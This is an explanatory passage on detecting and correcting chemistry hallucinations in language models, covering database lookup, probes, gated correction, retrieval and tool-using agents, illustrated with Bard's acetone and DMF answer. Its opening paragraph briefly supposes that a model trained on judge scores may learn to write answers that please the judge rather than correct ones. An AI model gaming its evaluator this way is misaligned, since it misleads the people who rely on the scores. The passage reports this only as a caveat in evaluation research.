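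Researchers still rely on language models to judge answers. Liu, Bie and colleagues (2026, *Game Theory Driven Multi-Agent Framework Mitigates Language Model Hallucination*) report that their chemistry model hallucinated 79% less than the model they started from, on 471 questions judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scores from the same judging method also guided the training, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to write answers that the judge scores highly.

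Comparing an answer's wording with a correct text takes fewer resources but is much worse at finding errors. *How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a sentence with wrong chemistry that scores above 90% on three standard measures of word overlap. Changing acetone's flash point from −18 °C to 18 °C in a sentence would barely lower such a score.

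### Looking up each claim

A database lookup checks the claim itself. Given the sentence "Acetone has the formula C₃H₈O", the software works as follows.

1. It extracts the compound, the property and the value.
2. It finds acetone's record in a database such as PubChem.
3. It compares the two values, exactly for a formula or within a tolerance for a measured property.
4. It flags a mismatch and can send the reference value, C₃H₆O, back to the model for a corrected answer.

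Agreement checks and semantic entropy can't do the last step because they have no reference value. But a lookup depends on the accuracy of its database. PubChem's mislabelled density for acetone at 20 °C could make the software flag a correct answer and replace it with a wrong one.

### Probes of a model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it generates text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe to spot invented names, dates and citations. Llama 3.3 70B wrote long answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked which details it could support. The probe learned to predict those marks from Llama's internal numbers, token by token. It reached an AUROC of 0.87, or 0.90 in a version that also adjusted the model slightly, compared with 0.71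 for semantic entropy. The marks were imperfect, since in a test with planted errors Claude found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors.

Probes work better on some sets of questions than on others. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors, and the best probes reached 0.91 on one set of questions. On another set, every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Four of the six tests in the paper put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of those four, a simple comparison of texts scored 0.98 without using the model's internal state, so high published scores on such tests are weak evidence that a detector works.

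Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, shifted the internal state of seven small models along the direction that their probes associated with errors, but this never turned a wrong answer into a right one. In the five larger models, the probability that the model gave to its own words detected errors better than the probe did. Users of commercial chatbots can't run probes because they have no access to the model's internal state.

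### A test on 528 chemistry prompts

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested database lookup on chemistry and compared it with the alternatives. They wrote 528 prompts about molecular formulas and several properties of molecules and crystals, including formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). They sorted the compounds by PubChem record number into four groups, from well known to rare or recent. Acetone is record 180, so it would be in the best-known group.

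Four models answered every prompt three times under each of five conditions:

- The model answered alone.
- The model criticised and revised its own answer without tools.
- The prompt contained the correct reference data from the start.
- Software checked the answer and returned a reference value only when a check failed. The paper calls this gated correction.
- The model wrote eight answers, and software selected one.

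When the models answered alone, they gave no wrong formulas for well-known compounds, but 58% of their formulas for the most recent compounds were wrong. Of the 98 wrong formulas, 96 were for the two rarer groups. However, all seven wrong dipole moments (a measure of how unevenly charge is spread over a molecule) were for well-known compounds such as nitrobenzene. These errors are more like a wrong flash point for acetone, but there were very few of them.

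Gated correction cut the error rate on formulas from 22% to 4%. The gain came almost entirely from two models.

| Model | Wrong formulas, alone | Wrong formulas, with gated correction | Formulas fixed minus broken | Formation energies fixed minus broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 8% | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 0% | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 20% | 2% | 23 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 1% | 58 | 1 |

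GPT-5.5 had almost no errors to fix. Claude Sonnet 5 still got 8% of formulas wrong after the check, so a lack of errors doesn't fully explain its small gain. Qwen3-235B had the most room to improve on formation energies, since 59% of its values were wrong. But the software caught none of the 57 errors it should have flagged, and the model hardly improved.

These percentages exclude replies in which the software found no formula, about 22% of replies both with and without gated correction. The corrections and the answer key came from the same databases, so an error in PubChem would have counted as correct.

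### Why detection limits the gain

Polat and colleagues explain the uneven gains with an equation for the error rate after correction. It uses five quantities:

- *e*₀ is the error rate before correction.
- *rd* is the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the software flags.
- *rp* is the repair rate, the share of flagged wrong answers that the model then corrects.
- φ is the share of right answers that the software flags by mistake.
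- ρ is the share of those that become wrong when the model rewrites them.

A final answer can be wrong for two reasons. It may have been wrong at the start and stayed wrong. A wrong answer becomes right only if the software flags it and the repair works, which has a probability of *rd* × *rp*, so a share *e*₀(1 − *rd* × *rp*) stays wrong. Or the answer may have been right at the start, and a false alarm led the model to break it. This adds (1 − *e*₀)φρ. The error rate after correction is therefore

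*e*₁ = *e*₀(1 − *rd* × *rp*) + (1 − *e*₀)φρ.

For formulas, *e*₀ was 0.22, *rd* was 0.82 and *rp* was 0.97. If the damage from false alarms is small enough to ignore,

*e*₁ = 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045,

or 4.5%, close to the 4% that Polat and colleagues measured.

Of 1,000 answers, 220 would initially be wrong. The software would flag 180 of them, and the model would repair 175. The remaining 45 errors would include 40 that the software missed and only five that the model failed to repair. Perfect repair would lower the error rate only from 4.5% to 4.0%, while perfect detection would lower it to 0.7%.

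The contrast is sharper for formation energies, where the software caught only 19% of the errors during correction. Repairing every error it caught would have lowered the error rate only from 31% to about 25%. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 24%, probably because a few answers changed by chance between runs. Across the properties, detection ranged from 19% to 94%, while repair worked 80–97% of the time. Repair is easier because the model only has to copy a number from the prompt.

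False alarms matter most when a model is nearly always right, as it probably is about acetone's formula. Suppose 1% of its answers are wrong, and detection and repair work as well as they did for formulas. If the software also flags 5% of the right answers and the model changes a fifth of those to wrong ones, the error rate rises from 1% to 1.2%.

Correction lowered accuracy when Polat and colleagues tried the method on 35 physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all of them right on their own, but only 97% and 94% after correction. The errors came from an outdated convention in the reference data and disappeared once the researchers fixed it. On the half-lives of 63 isotopes, where the models made more mistakes, correction raised accuracy from 81% to 91%.

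### False alarms

Polat and colleagues also ran four kinds of check on the same saved answers. The table shows the checks' precision and recall for formulas as counts, assuming 100 answers of which 22 are wrong.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged (of 22) | Right answers flagged (of 78) |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup | 20 | 19 |
| Model judge | 16 | 3 |
| Agreement across eight samples | 19 | 28 |
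| Semantic entropy | 20 | 46 |

The judge is the best choice for anyone who must review every flag by hand, though it misses more errors. Semantic entropy flags more than half of the correct answers, and it failed to track the made-up functional groups in the reasoning traces that Li, Ren and colleagues studied.

Nineteen false alarms is a lot for a comparison with PubChem. The software may have been flagging side remarks, since an audit later in the study found that 203 of 205 flags were irrelevant to the answer. The false alarms did little harm to answers about formulas, where correction fixed 86 answers and introduced errors in six.

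The order changes for formation energies, where agreement across samples caught 67% of errors, semantic entropy 57%, the judge 53% and the lookup only 31%. Polat and colleagues therefore added the agreement check to the lookup. Detection during correction rose from 19% to about 94%, but the error rate didn't improve. The combined check flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones, because the values varied between samples even when the original answer was right. The agreement check also provided no reference value, and only 46% of the answers it flagged were correct on the second attempt.

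Checking whether a model's samples agree worked better on rare formulas than Polat and colleagues expected. They had predicted that a model would confidently repeat the same wrong formula, but the samples usually disagreed, and the check caught 86% of the errors. This is compatible with the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found. A model that guesses the formula of a new drug has no particular wrong answer to repeat, while a wrong value that is common in its training text may come up every time. For acetone, repeated errors seem more likely.

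The software's flags were also a better guide to reliability than the models' own confidence. The models rated their chance of being right at 87% on average, and 83% of the answers were right. Averaged over all levels of confidence, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 14 percentage points, compared with nine points for a score based on the share of checks an answer passed.

### Errors in the checking itself

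Several failures came from how the software read answers or from what it compared them with.

The clearest case involved the band gap, a property that determines how well a material conducts electricity. The reference values were calculated by a method that gives results 1–2 electronvolts below experimental values, while the models usually gave the experimental ones. Of the 116 band-gap answers that the software flagged as errors, 107 were correct experimental values. When Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero. A checker that had only acetone's closed-cup flash point would also flag a correct open-cup value as an error.

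Formatting can also make the software miss errors. It could read "C3H6O" but not "C₃H₆O", which uses subscript characters, so it treated formulas with subscripts as no answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that the researchers tested separately, often wrote formulas this way. Half of the formulas the model committed to were wrong, and correction made no difference because the software detected almost none of the errors.

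An automatic check can also mark correct answers as wrong. In the first run on physical constants, correction seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. But about 23 of the 29 original "errors" were correct numbers in scientific notation, such as 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, that the software had misread by dropping the exponent. For these, the correction step only led the models to write the same numbers in a format the software could read.

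When the models critiqued their own answers without tools, their error rate on formation energies rose from 31% to 38%, because they corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong. The error rate on formulas changed by at most one percentage point. Polat and colleagues also tested Chain-of-Verification, a more elaborate method in which a model writes questions about its own claims, answers them separately and revises. About a quarter of the answers from this method used a typographic minus sign that the software misread. After the researchers corrected for this, the error rate on formation energies was 29.5%, slightly better than the 31.3% for answers without review. They didn't recalculate the self-critique result, so part of the rise to 38% may come from the same misreading. Neither method helped much, which makes sense if the model lacks the fact it is trying to check.

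Writing eight answers and selecting one worked better than gated correction for formation energies, with an error rate of 21% compared with 24%. This approach helps when a model produces the right value some of the time, but the full run would cost about $212, compared with $46 for gated correction.

### Retrieval

Polat and colleagues report that gated correction had a failure rate of 25% on formulas, compared with 43% for retrieval, which gives the model the right record before it answers. A failure means either a wrong formula or a reply in which the software found no formula. Almost all the retrieval failures were of the second kind, and in 65% of those replies the correct formula was present but the software couldn't connect it to the compound. The 43% therefore reflects the limits of the software more than those of retrieval.

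In a more realistic test in the same paper, software looked up each compound in PubChem by name and put the record in the prompt. It found all 141 compounds. The models then gave a wrong formula in 0.2% of replies, and the software found no formula in another 4.8%. The total failure rate was about 5%, a fifth of the rate for gated correction. For a molecule with a well-known name, such as acetone, looking up the record first seems to be the better method. It requires a lookup for every question, while gated correction needed one for about a third of the formula answers, but PubChem lookups are free.

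Retrieval was much less useful for crystals, because one compound can have several forms. The software found only 27 of 127, and for rutile, a form of titanium dioxide, it returned the symmetry of a different form. Questions about acetone's flash point or density carry a similar but smaller risk, since the record may list several values for different conditions.

Retrieval helps less with questions that aren't lookups. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the five most relevant passages for each of 1,932 questions. Scores rose by an average of 17.4% relative to those without retrieval. But the larger models gained nothing on general chemistry questions, perhaps because they had already learned the material in training. GPT-4o's score fell from 74.6% to 73.9% and o1's from 85.8% to 85.5%. One small chemistry model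 did worse overall with the passages.

The contents of the collection also matter. Its PubChem records had names, structures, formulas and molecular weights but no flash points, so those records could not have corrected Bard's table.

### Chemistry agents

In an agent, the model's output triggers each lookup. For ChemCrow, an early example from 2024, Bran and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of 18 tools for tasks such as searching the literature, checking safety data and planning reactions. The model wrote out the next step and named a tool and an input. Text generation then paused while a program ran the tool and added the result to the context. This repeated until the model gave a final answer.

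Bran and colleagues warn that a tool is useless if the model reasons badly about it, and that a tool's wrong output can lead the model to a wrong conclusion. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, later measured both problems with an improved agent with 29 tools. GPT-4o scored 0% alone and 70% with the tools when converting SMILES strings into chemical names. On general chemistry questions, the tools lowered its score from 80.5% to 71.0%.

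A chemist helped classify the agent's errors. On the specialised tasks, over 99% came from the tools, mostly from programs that predict reactions or properties imperfectly. On the general questions, over 90% were reasoning errors, and in some of these the agent analysed the question correctly but gave the wrong final answer. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the question. These results come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer models may do better.

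As with web search, an agent's score doesn't show how good its language model is. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) argues that researchers should credit the score to the whole system unless they test the parts separately.

### What a check would have done for Bard's answer

Bard's comparison of acetone and DMF had six wrong figures and a false conclusion. The software of Polat and colleagues doesn't cover flash points or explosive limits. If someone added NIOSH's values, with a sensible tolerance for each property, it should flag all six wrong figures, provided it can read them correctly. But Bard's table names the two solvents only in the header, and the software assigns each value to the nearest compound name, so it might treat DMF's figures as acetone's.

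Gated correction would fix the table if it parsed the table correctly. But the claims that DMF ignites at a lower temperature and evaporates more easily would remain in the text, because a database of single values has no entry for either comparison. The opening "Yes" would also remain. Sending the whole answer back for a rewrite might change the verdict, but Stuart noticed that Bard's conclusions had already contradicted one table.

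Polat and colleagues found the same limit in 52 tasks that use a fact in a further step, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula or comparing the molar masses of two compounds. The models got 83% right alone and 80% with gated correction of the underlying facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The software fixed only 28% of the final answers that were wrong because of a wrong fact, and its rewriting made 8% of the right answers wrong.

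The researchers then had software calculate the final answer from the checked facts. When the model's own answer differed, the software gave it the calculated answer, which the model only had to repeat. Accuracy rose to 90%, with 19 answers corrected and five made wrong. Most of the gain came from Qwen3-235B, which rose from 73% to 100%. DeepSeek v4 Pro fell from 96% to 92%, and the other two models gained two points each.

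The same approach could catch Bard's false comparisons. A program can extract "DMF has a lower flash point", look up the flash points (136 °F for DMF and 0 °F for acetone), and flag the claim as false. Bard's verdict is harder to check, because someone first has to define "more of a fire hazard" as something a program can calculate. If the definition is a lower flash point, the program correctly picks acetone. If the program counts how many properties look worse for each solvent, the two tie, because acetone has the lower flash point and higher vapour pressure, while DMF has the lower autoignition temperature and a slightly lower explosive limit. Adding the width of the explosive range would give DMF the higher count, and the program would approve Bard's "Yes".
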